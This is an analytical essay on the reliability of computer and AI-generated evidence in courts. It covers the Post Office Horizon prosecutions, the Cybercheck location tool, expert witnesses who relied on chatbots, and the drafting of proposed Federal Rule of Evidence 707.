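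The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded in 1997 that section 69 served "no useful purpose". It thought that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or the result of data-entry mistakes, which a certificate that the machine was working would not catch. It also pointed out that people often rely on records from somebody else's computer and cannot vouch for it. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the change took effect the next year. According to the official notes to the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999*, courts would then presume a computer was working, and the party offering the computer evidence would have to prove it only if there was evidence that it might not have been.

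According to the Law Gazette, the commission and the vast majority of those it consulted believed this would "work fairly". But Christie argues in *The Law Commission and section 69* that the commission misunderstood or misrepresented the sources it cited for the reliability of computers. Two of its three main experts have confirmed that it misrepresented them.

### How a shortfall became a crime

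In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, entered each sale and payment at the counter. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold, and the sub-postmaster compared this with what was there. If the branch held less, Horizon showed a shortfall, and the Post Office told sub-postmasters that their contracts required them to repay it.

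Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty* that a court would treat a shortfall in the computer record as real unless the defendant could show that the computer was not operating correctly. Even an accurate record could show only that money was missing, not that the sub-postmaster had taken it. Someone might have given a customer too much change, or an assistant might have stolen the money.

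Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in a Hampshire village, called the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000 and saw it double while she followed its instructions. She could not keep trading without accepting Horizon's figures, so she signed accounts she knew were wrong. The Post Office charged her with stealing about £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. It dropped that charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting. Many others made similar pleas, and no court tested the computer evidence against them.

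Seema Misra contested the Post Office's charge that she had stolen about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for records of Horizon's faults. A few weeks before her trial in October 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug affecting about 60 branches. It removed a discrepancy from the sub-postmaster's screen but left it in the Post Office's central accounts. The notes of the discussion included a warning that the bug could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. Nobody told Misra's lawyers about the bug. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. A Post Office lawyer hoped the result would deter other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

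Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge in charge of the public inquiry, estimated in 2025 that courts across the United Kingdom had convicted about 1,000 people using Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60 faced prosecution but were not convicted. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of those convicted, in cases where it was also the alleged victim and the investigator.

### Who had the error logs

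In theory, the presumption was easy to overcome. A defendant only had to produce evidence that Horizon might have been faulty, not prove that it had caused the shortfall. The prosecution would then have to prove that the system was working. But the best evidence was in Fujitsu's Known Error Log, where its support staff recorded faults and workarounds. Fujitsu also kept a detailed record of each branch's transactions. Its contract limited how many extracts from this record the Post Office could have each year without paying more, and prosecutors often did without them.

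The presumption did not require the Post Office to produce any of this material, but a separate law required it to produce at least some. Since 1996, English prosecutors have had to disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defense. The Post Office repeatedly failed to do so. Fujitsu had no such duty of its own because it was not a party to the prosecutions, although its engineers gave evidence in some of them.

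In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The engineer later told the public inquiry that he had not understood the duties of an expert witness. Defendants who were appealing did not see the barrister's advice until 2020. If judges had required evidence of reliability before each trial, they might still have missed the bugs, because the same engineer could have vouched for the system. But the Post Office would have had to offer evidence that the defense could challenge, rather than wait for the defense to find a fault.

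### Bates v Post Office, the appeals and the 2024 Act

Sub-postmaster Alan Bates and 554 other claimants obtained the error records through a civil lawsuit against the Post Office, which at first resisted disclosing the Known Error Log. In December 2019, after a trial on Horizon's reliability, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. He found that the original version, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust" and that its replacement was better but still had significant faults.

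One Horizon bug is named after the Scottish village of Dalmellington, where a sub-postmaster recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash in 2015. The screen did not clear after she pressed the key to confirm. She pressed it again several times, and Horizon recorded the £8,000 four times. It therefore showed that she had received £32,000 and had a shortfall of £24,000. When Fujitsu investigated, it found 112 similar incidents at 88 branches over five years.

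Fraser also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. In the original version of Horizon, they could insert transactions that appeared to come from the branch, so even a complete transaction record could not always show who had made an entry.

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 of 42 former sub-postmasters, including Hamilton and Misra. It held that the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating shortfalls recorded by an unreliable system as definite losses and leaving defendants to show there had been none. The other three appeals failed because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those prosecutions.

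Appeals were slow, and by early 2024 courts had overturned only about 100 convictions. Parliament then quashed most of the rest by statute on May 24, 2024, as Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) recounts. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act covered England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own law. Ministers accepted that the Act would probably clear some people who had committed crimes. Reviewing each case would have left many innocent people waiting even longer, and some of the records no longer existed.

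The Act does not cover prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions, which handles welfare benefits. The department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

### Why "usually right" was not enough

Horizon processed most transactions correctly, which the Post Office took as a reason to trust it in court. But prosecutors picked accounts that showed a shortfall, and a bug that creates false shortfalls will be much more common among those than among accounts in general.

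Suppose 10,000 branches each complete 12 monthly accounts a year, or 120,000 in total. If a bug creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000, it will produce 12 a year. If sub-postmasters steal money in another one in 10,000, there will also be 12 thefts. The system is right about 99.99 percent of the accounts, yet only half of the shortfalls it reports are thefts. Over 15 years, the bug would put 180 innocent people under suspicion. As with large fingerprint searches, a low error rate does not make a particular accusation reliable when real cases are also rare.

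Traffic lights are also a poor comparison because a broken light usually fails for every driver, so somebody soon reports it. A software fault may appear only when a user presses a key twice at the wrong moment, while everyone else's transactions go through normally. Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* that neither section 69's demand for proof of proper operation nor the presumption that replaced it reflects how software behaves. A large program always has some faults, so it is better to ask whether a fault could have produced the disputed figure than to ask whether the program was "working properly", a question with no useful answer.

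Evidence that did not depend on Horizon would have helped to show whether a shortfall was real. For example, a bank might have counted a bag of cash and found less than the sub-postmaster had declared. There was usually no such evidence in the cases where the Court of Appeal overturned convictions.

### Proposals for a new rule

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It suggested that any reform should cover material that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection programs, but not material that a device merely records, such as emails and photographs. The ministry counted breathalyzer readings as recorded material. This is doubtful, because a breathalyzer calculates its result with code that may contain errors, as the Alcotest's did. American lawyers have also argued about how much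 a rule on "machine-generated" evidence should cover.

The simplest proposal was to bring back section 69. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, moved an amendment to do this in February 2026 and argued that the presumption in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). She withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to keep working on the problem.

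Restoring the old wording might have achieved little. Years after section 69 was repealed, Fujitsu employees routinely stated in Horizon prosecutions, in language close to the section's, that the system had been operating properly at all material times. Section 69 may also have failed to prevent wrongful convictions in an earlier scandal over Capture, accounting software that sub-postmasters used in the 1990s, when the section was still in force. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for those sub-postmasters, told the Lords that Capture was faulty and that there were probably fewer than 30 convictions involving it, as Parallel Parliament records. In March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the first appeal.

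Others would vary the requirement by type of system. In *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, Mason (2025) would keep the presumption only for instruments that courts already recognize as trustworthy. In *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) propose three levels of scrutiny and would place the burden on the prosecution.

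In 2020, the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues, including Ladkin, Mason and Christie, had suggested a two-stage procedure. The proponent would first disclose the system's known faults, its change records, and any audits of how its developers managed errors and security. If these raised doubts, the proponent would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence in the case. This seems the most promising of the proposals, because it starts with records that a competent developer already keeps and does not require anyone to prove a program free of bugs. It would still depend on the proponent disclosing the records honestly, and the list of known faults might be short only because nobody had looked for them.

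### The burden on routine cases

The main objection to reform is the burden it could place on prosecutions. Prosecutors use computer evidence in cases ranging from complex fraud to speeding, and DIGIT notes that having to prove every device reliable could slow these cases down. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for criminal courts, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of such a requirement in May (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026)).

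This is a good argument against requiring proof in every case, but few reformers still wanted that. Chakrabarti's second amendment, proposed in March, would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or that the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge. For other computer evidence, the court would have had to be "reasonably satisfied" that it was reliable. Most speeding cases would presumably have gone ahead as before. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, added that France, Germany and India had stricter rules and that their criminal courts had not ground to a halt. He based this on a short summary in a minister's letter, which is limited evidence of how courts in those countries apply their rules.

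An exception for unchallenged evidence also has a weakness. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron, an independent member, asked how defendants could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. When Hamilton pleaded guilty, she had no way of knowing what was in Fujitsu's log. The amendment would have required court rules to provide a reasonable opportunity for challenge, but it did not specify what the prosecution must disclose beforehand.

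Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, because the minister, Baroness Levitt, preferred to act through court rules. The bill became law without changing the presumption. In May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved a narrower proposal for ministers to discuss with the peers involved. Its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the proposal as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for hearsay, meaning statements made outside the courtroom. The next set of rules, which mostly took effect in October 2026, did not change the hearsay rules.

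The committee may also lack the power to go much further. It agreed in June that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because judges decide that under the common law (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026)). The presumption is also part of the common law, so abolishing it would probably take an act of Parliament or a ruling from a senior court.

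One of the existing conditions, in section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, is that when a machine's output depends on information a person supplied, the party relying on the output must prove that the information was accurate. This deals with wrong data that someone typed in, the kind of error the Law Commission worried about in 1997. It would not help a sub-postmaster who entered the right amount if the computer then recorded it four times.

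## Cybercheck and chatbots: AI answers offered without validation

The sub-postmasters cleared their names with the help of Fujitsu's records of Horizon's faults, but Cybercheck, an AI tool used against defendants in several American murder cases, keeps almost none of the data behind its conclusions. Prosecutors offered its reports as proof that a suspect had been at the scene, although nobody had shown how often the tool was wrong. Expert witnesses who rely on chatbots have since run into some of the same problems.

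### What Cybercheck was supposed to do

Global Intelligence, a small Canadian company, sold Cybercheck to police as a way to find out, without a warrant, where a suspect had been. An investigator typed in the details of a case, and the software searched public web pages to build a "cyber profile" of the suspect from names, email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers. It then reported whether a device linked to that profile had made contact with a wireless network near the crime scene, sometimes years before the search. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that more than 700 algorithms did this without human help. He said in November 2022 that 345 agencies had run about 24,000 searches. The main investigation of the tool, Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024), found prices as low as $309 a case.

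On August 2, 2020, gunmen in Akron, Ohio, fired at a family's car and killed a 20-month-old boy. Police suspected Phillip Mendoza, but location records from Sprint and Google did not place him or his devices near the scene. Two years later, a three-page Cybercheck report placed him there, with a stated accuracy of 93.13 percent. Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, noticed that the report was for August 20, apparently because a police employee had entered the wrong date. Cybercheck also produced a second report, for August 2, that was otherwise identical, including the time of day, the network addresses and the accuracy score. The company stood by both reports and said the same device often turns up at the same place on different dates.

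That is possible, but the typing mistake accidentally tested Cybercheck. A report that a suspect was at the scene is useful only if Cybercheck would probably have reported something else had he been elsewhere. If it places suspects at the scene on whatever date the police enter, its report is equally probable whether or not the suspect was there, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the report is worthless as evidence. Two dates are too few to show that Cybercheck worked this way. The police could have learned much more by entering another 20 random dates.

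### Where the accuracy figures came from

Mosher gave several accuracy figures under oath. In a Texas murder case, Cybercheck linked the suspect to a wireless printer near the crime scene with a claimed accuracy of 97.25 percent. In an Akron robbery case, Mosher said its conclusions were 98.2 percent accurate, according to an NBC News report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The defense's filing in that case did not explain how the figure was calculated. Mosher also testified that Cybercheck had been wrong only once in about 2,900 searches for people's locations.

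These claims are inconsistent. If each of the 2,900 searches had a 98.2 percent chance of being right, about 52 should have been wrong. Either the scores did not measure the chance of being right, or the company had missed most of its errors.

The second explanation is plausible, because the company could count an error only if somebody discovered where the suspect had really been and reported it. The FBI's old claim of one fingerprint error in 11 million had the same flaw. Some of Cybercheck's customers did find mistakes. When an Ohio state investigator checked an email address that Cybercheck had linked to a suspect, the provider said the address had never existed. A detective in Aurora, Colorado, visited a house where Cybercheck had reported a particular router, but the resident of more than 20 years had never owned a router by that name. An analyst in Mississippi called the information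 about suspects in a missing-child case "completely false". The Ohio agency began testing the tool after Mosher's testimony, so its experience doesn't disprove his count, but it makes such a low error rate hard to believe.

Aurora's police department was more satisfied, telling Wired that Cybercheck had been "beneficial" in two of five cases. A senior prosecutor in Summit County, which includes Akron, said that in the cases that went to trial, some of its findings matched what detectives had found. These matches are weak evidence that Cybercheck works, because detectives often gave it the name of someone they already suspected. A tool that always agreed with detectives would be right as often as they were but add nothing to their evidence.

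### How lawyers exposed the gaps

In the first two Ohio murder trials in which prosecutors used Cybercheck, the defense did not challenge it. Juries convicted both men, Salah Mahdi and Adarus Black, and an appeals court upheld the convictions.

Lawyers who did ask questions found problems quickly. In the case of Javion Rankin, also charged with murder in Akron, the defense requested the software, a list of the sources that placed Rankin near the scene and the data behind the accuracy score. The prosecution filed no written opposition, and the judge ordered disclosure in June 2023, according to the appeal decision on FindLaw. Mosher refused because the methods were proprietary, so the judge excluded the evidence. Mosher had testified that the software had about a million lines of code, but according to Malarcik, experts in another case saw only a couple of hundred lines, for searching public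 websites.

Mosher also changed his testimony about outside review. In two Akron cases he said nobody had peer-reviewed Cybercheck, but in a third he said the University of Saskatchewan had. When a judge ordered him to produce the study, he sent a 47-page document that looked like a user manual and named no reviewers. The university said that it had not created the document and that its research for the company had never gone through peer review.

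Mosher told a Colorado court that he had testified as an expert in two Canadian cases. Canadian prosecutors said he had testified in neither, and Colorado prosecutors later dropped the charges in that case. An Ohio prosecutor called the matter a misunderstanding, but by late 2024 the county sheriff was investigating whether Mosher had lied under oath.

By then, only one court had held a Daubert hearing on Cybercheck, in the Texas case in January 2024. The prosecutor withdrew the evidence halfway through the hearing, before the defense could cross-examine Mosher, because investigators could no longer find the printer. The jury convicted the defendant without it. In Mendoza's case, prosecutors withdrew the report two days before a planned hearing, and he later pleaded guilty. They also withdrew Cybercheck reports in three other Summit County cases. In New York, a judge had excluded the evidence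 in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted. State police there still cited Cybercheck that year when they charged a man with a murder committed in 2003. Gomez (2024) reported in *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* that a police investigator and Mosher both knew that local prosecutors had concerns about Cybercheck.

In September 2024, the Ohio Court of Appeals reversed orders excluding Cybercheck from two brothers' murder trials (*State v. Carr*, 2024). According to Wired, the reasons were unrelated to whether the technology worked.

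### Which Daubert factor would have stopped it?

Researchers could have tested Cybercheck by asking volunteers to carry GPS trackers for a month, then entering their names with 300 places and times where they had been and 300 where they had not. If Cybercheck had placed no one at any of the 300 false locations, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on its false positive rate would have been about 1 percent. Mosher instead testified that any skilled investigator would reach "the exact same results" from public data. Rob Lee, an expert in public-data investigations at the SANS Institute, where Mosher had taken courses, doubted this. He said that to find out whether a device had contacted a wireless network, investigators would have to intercept the signal or get logs from the device or network, and neither is public.

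The peer review factor would have stopped Cybercheck only if someone had checked Mosher's statement about the University of Saskatchewan. A judge who accepted that statement would have counted the factor in Mosher's favor.

Cybercheck did badly on controlling standards. It linked one email address to both defendants in the Akron robbery, and nobody could tell how it had verified the address. Mosher said that storing everything the software searched would take zettabytes, each more than a trillion gigabytes. But to check a link between an email address and a suspect, another investigator would have needed only a saved copy of the pages that supported it and any that contradicted it.

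The general acceptance test could have misled a judge, because 345 agencies sounds like a lot of support. Most were customers with no obvious way to check the answers, whereas crime laboratories are supposed to validate STRmix before using it in casework.

The error rate was the factor most likely to keep Cybercheck out of court. A judge could have asked how many people with known whereabouts the company had tested it on, and how often it had been wrong. The company would have needed a validation study to answer; a percentage printed on a report would not have been enough. But judges rarely ask unless the opposing side objects, and nobody objected in the trials of Mahdi and Black.

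### Matter of Weber

Chatbots reached the courts through experts who used them as assistants. *Matter of Weber* (2024), from the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York, concerned a trust that had owned a house in the Bahamas. The beneficiary claimed that his aunt, the trustee, should have sold the house years earlier and invested the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated how much $250,000 would have grown in a Vanguard index fund and used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check his calculations. On the stand, Ranson could not remember what he had asked Copilot, name its sources or explain how it worked. He insisted that people in his field generally accepted such tools but could not name a publication to support this.

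Judge Jonathan Schopf asked Copilot on a court computer what $250,000 invested in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answer was $949,070.97. The same question produced $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000 on two other court computers. None of these matched Ranson's figure. Schopf thought that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question.

Copilot's three figures varied by only about 0.3 percent, which would hardly matter in an estimate of damages. Fingerprint examiners also change some of their answers when they see the same prints again. A bigger worry is that all three figures could be wrong, for example if Copilot misread the fund's returns each time. Schopf did not calculate the correct figure, though anyone could do so by compounding the fund's published returns in a spreadsheet. If Ranson had shown that calculation, nobody would have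 needed a validation study of Copilot.

Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, and whether its calculations were good enough for court. Copilot recommended that experts verify them. He took this as a sign that Copilot's developers knew it needed supervision. The advice was sensible, but a chatbot's description of its own reliability is no better a measurement than Cybercheck's accuracy scores.

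Ranson's testimony would have failed even if he had not used Copilot. His calculation ran from 2004, although the trust did not own the house until 2008, and he had skipped the standard analysis in his field because it cost too much. Schopf nevertheless used the case to rule that lawyers in his court must disclose that evidence is AI-generated before they offer it, and that such evidence should go through a Frye hearing.

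*Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that AI needs no special rule. An expert who calculates investment returns in a spreadsheet probably has to hand over the spreadsheet so that the other side can check the assumptions, and the same duty covers questions to a chatbot. This seems right for Ranson's calculation, since the missing work would have been a problem with any tool. The argument is weaker when nobody can trace an answer step by step, because the question alone does not show how the chatbot reached it.

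A federal court in New York was more lenient the next year, as Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* (2025) reports. A man had sued the retailer Harbor Freight after the head of an axe came off its handle and injured him. His expert used ChatGPT to confirm a proposal for a safer design, and the judge refused to exclude the testimony. If an engineer can defend a design without a chatbot, a court has little reason to reject his opinion because he also asked one. But the chatbot's agreement shouldn't make a jury more confident in his opinion unless someone has shown that the chatbot usually rejects bad designs.

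### Kohls v. Ellison

Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, used a chatbot to help write a sworn statement for Minnesota's attorney general. The state was defending a law against deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) meant to harm political candidates or sway elections. The statement cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

Hancock explained that he had given GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a list of points to turn into a paragraph. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT ‘hallucinations’ in court statement* reports that his notes included "[cite]" to remind himself to add references later. GPT-4o made up references instead. Hancock normally used software to check the references in his academic articles, but he had not done so here.

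In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's statement in *Kohls v. Ellison*. She did not do a full Daubert analysis, because the rules of evidence are looser when a court is only deciding whether to block a law temporarily. She believed the false citations were an innocent mistake and accepted that Hancock was qualified, but she wrote that including them "shatters his credibility with this Court" and refused to consider a corrected version. She added that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the results.

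Hancock stood by every point he had made, including those that cited invented sources. Those points may have been right, but a reader who looked up the sources would have found no support for them. The two false citations also make a reader wonder what else he did not check.

The errors are weak evidence of how often current chatbots invent sources, because newer models have replaced GPT-4o. Hancock could have caught the errors by looking up each article, as a lawyer can with the citations in a brief.

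### The Houston explosion

An expert in a Texas lawsuit let a chatbot do much more. In January 2020, a gas leak at Watson Grinding, a Houston manufacturer, caused an explosion that killed three people. Victims sued the industrial company 3M, which had serviced the site's gas detectors. 3M hired an engineer, Josh Autenrieth, at $475 an hour to write an independent report.

The plaintiffs' lawyers found a document among the expert witness's materials that appeared to come from an AI. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) reports that they interrupted his deposition for three hours while he collected 350 pages of ChatGPT logs. He had uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" Koebler's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (2026) quotes a prompt in which he requested "an exceptional expert witness report defending the standard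 of care at 3M" and told ChatGPT to show that 3M was "0% at fault". The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80 percent of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (September 2026).

3M then tried to disqualify its own expert, and the plaintiffs called him to the stand so the jury could hear how he had written the report. The jury found 3M 30 percent responsible and awarded $61.5 million. The logs probably did not help 3M, but they may not have decided the case. The company is also appealing two similar verdicts that found it partly responsible for the explosion.

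Lawyers have long looked for experts who will support their clients, and some experts decide what to conclude before they examine the evidence. A chatbot makes this easier because it can write a fluent argument for either side within minutes. If ChatGPT would have written a report clearing 3M regardless of what happened at Watson Grinding, the report was no evidence that 3M was blameless. Asking ChatGPT for a second report that blamed 3M entirely would have helped to test this. If the two reports were about equally convincing, neither should have persuaded anyone.

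### What logging and testing can fix

In all of these cases a human expert vouched for the AI's output, so the ordinary rules on experts applied. A proposed federal rule would cover AI evidence that no expert vouches for. An expert could have avoided some of the faults in these cases more easily than others.

Missing records are the easiest problem to fix. An expert can save every prompt and answer, the model's name and version, the date, and any files or web pages the model used. The log has to be complete, because an expert could otherwise repeat a question until the chatbot gave the answer the client wants, then save only that conversation, which would look respectable on its own. If the chatbot gives that answer one time in ten, an expert who asks 20 times has an 88 percent chance of getting it at least once. A full log lets the opponent see how the expert got the answers, though it does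 not make them more accurate. It would expose a prompt like the one in Houston, but experts who know that the other side may read their prompts might phrase them more carefully or leave some out.

Varying answers are also manageable. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, and those with web access may find different pages each time. An expert can ask the same question 50 times and report the range of answers, though this does not reveal a mistake that the chatbot makes every time. For a calculation like Ranson's, it is better to have the chatbot write a spreadsheet formula, which others can inspect and which gives the same result every time.

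Model changes are harder to deal with. A company can update a chatbot without changing its name, so an opponent who repeats the expert's question a year later may be testing different software. The same problem arose in New Jersey, where the version of TrueAllele used against Corey Pickett was newer than the studies of it. An expert can record the version, but only the company can keep it available. Testers can at least run the same questions on each new version, which takes little work once they have questions with known answers.

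Testers can check whether leading prompts change a chatbot's answers by varying the wording and keeping the facts the same. They could take 100 old accidents whose causes investigators have established and ask the chatbot about each one three times, once neutrally, once on the company's behalf and once on the victims' behalf. If the stated cause often changes with the side asking, the chatbot's answers depend too much on the prompt. Asking neutral questions would help, but the expert would still need to know how often the neutral answers are right.

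Validating an AI answer requires an error rate for the task itself. The judge in Weber had no evidence of Copilot's reliability, either in general or for the calculation it was supposed to check. Testers could measure the error rate by asking Copilot to calculate the growth of several hundred investments and comparing its answers with a spreadsheet. A good result would support using Copilot for similar calculations, but not for deciding whether a trustee should have sold a house.

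Some expert opinions have no ground truth to test against. Investigators concluded that a faulty hose leaked the gas in Houston, so researchers could in principle test how well a chatbot identifies the causes of explosions. But whether 3M bore 0 or 30 percent of the fault depends on how careful a company ought to be, so no validation study could give a chatbot or a human engineer an error rate for that judgment. Courts let human experts testify on questions of care if they can explain their reasoning and defend it under cross-examination. An engineer who takes his reasoning from ChatGPT would have to be able to defend it himself.

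## Proposed Federal Rule 707: an admissibility test written for AI

An engineer who lets ChatGPT write his report still has to testify as an expert, so the judge can hold him to Rule 702. But a party can also offer an AI claim without an expert witness. A police officer might run a photograph through a face recognition program and tell the jury whom the program picked out. No federal rule clearly requires anyone to show that the program is reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, began studying AI in 2023 and has since drafted a proposed Rule 707, which would hold AI output to much the same test as a human expert's testimony.

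### How AI evidence can avoid Rule 702

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that a party can get AI output to the jury through a lay witness, someone who does not testify as an expert, such as a technician who ran the program but cannot explain it. The party can also rely on Rule 902(13), which accepts a written certificate in place of a live witness to show that a record came from a particular electronic process.

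The certificate deals only with authenticity, meaning whether the record is what the party says it is. It can show that a printout came from a face recognition program, but not that the program picked the right face. Fujitsu's employees gave English courts similar assurances that Horizon had been operating properly, but these did not show that a particular shortfall was real.

Other rules do not close this gap. The hearsay rule stops most witnesses from repeating what other people said outside court, but the committee thinks it probably does not apply to AI. The usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Another rule bars lay witnesses from giving opinions that require specialized knowledge, but a technician who reads out a result can reply that the opinion is not his. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's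 *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the extreme example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator, which he says no rule squarely prevents.

Lawyers disagree about whether this happens in practice. The Justice Department told the committee in May 2026 that the problem had yet to appear in court, and that judges could already demand an expert under their general power to manage trials. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders were seeing such evidence in their cases. Owens cited Cellebrite, a tool police use to extract data from phones. A plain copy of a phone may not need an expert, but using AI to search the copy for patterns or infer who knows whom is a form of analysis. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who has advised the committee, said that a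 judge could currently admit the results of such an analysis through a lay witness without applying Rule 702.

The Justice Department and the defenders could both be accurately describing what they see. If judges demand an expert whenever someone objects, the written rulings will show few problems, but there may be no ruling when nobody objects, as in the first two Cybercheck trials.

### The 2025 draft and its critics

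The first version of Rule 707 had two sentences. It covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have applied to a witness who gave the same conclusion. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments", according to Uslaner (2026). Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* cites the committee's example of a malpractice suit in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed something. A physician who gave that opinion in court would have to satisfy Rule 702, so the report would too.

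The committee voted eight to one in May 2025 to publish the draft, with only the Justice Department opposed. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025) reports that the department also cast the only vote against publication in June, when the committee's parent body approved it. Members had not committed to adopting the rule and wanted comments partly to find out whether they needed one.

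Of the 59 written comments that arrived by the February 2026 deadline, three supported the draft as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought it was time for a rule because parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* gives the main argument for the rule, that AI output often works like expert testimony and so should have to meet the same standard.

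Opponents of the rule generally agreed that courts should not admit unreliable AI evidence. In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, a law firm and policy center that promotes free enterprise, applauded the rule's goals but urged the committee to reject it. It predicted that the text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Several other commenters feared that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would give parties an approved way to avoid calling one. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that critics also called the draft premature or expected it to cause too many side disputes.

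Roth answered the fear that Rule 707 would let parties submit AI output without an expert in a comment letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*: "On the contrary, the status quo already allows this." She is right that the draft would have added a requirement where there may now be none. Still, a rule can change what lawyers do as well as what judges allow. A company that now pays an expert $475 an hour might read Rule 707 as an invitation to submit a printout and a few studies instead, and the opponent would have no one to cross-examine.

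Most commenters also thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it might cover faxes, emails and plain copies of phones. The exemption for simple instruments was too vague to solve this. A breathalyzer looks simple, but it runs on code that can contain errors, as the Alcotest's did.

Some wanted a standard written specifically for machines. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) quotes a January submission objecting that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into a world of models and algorithms. The committee rejected the idea because courts would then apply different standards to the same output depending on whether an expert presented it, which would let a party whose software failed one test try the other.

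### The May 2026 redraft

The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, prepared three new versions. One required an expert to show the judge that the AI was reliable. Another also required an expert to testify before the jury, which would have made Rule 707 nearly pointless, since Rule 702 already covers AI evidence presented by an expert. Members preferred the third, which usually requires an expert but allows exceptions.

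Part (a) of that version sets out the four conditions in full instead of referring to Rule 702. The proponent must establish that the AI output will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The redraft does not repeat the words "more likely than not", which the committee added to Rule 702 in 2023, but Furman makes clear in the accompanying note that this standard applies here too. The committee proposed a separate amendment that would make it the default standard for nearly all rulings on admissibility.

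Under part (b), the proponent must "ordinarily" provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but "in exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof. The note's examples of such proof are convincing validation tests and objective studies with a low error rate. Capra expected that experts might become unnecessary for some AI as the technology improved.

This expert may never appear before the jury. Roth pointed out that the draft refers to "providing" an expert, which she took to allow a written statement, as judges already accept in Daubert hearings. Once the judge has admitted the output, the proponent could present it at trial without an expert. The opponent could still call an expert or show that the system had given inconsistent answers, but would have nobody to question about the system's weaknesses. The committee acknowledged the problem and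 suggested that judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. A warning seems a weak substitute for testimony. An expert who has already persuaded the judge could usually answer questions in front of the jury too, at little extra cost.

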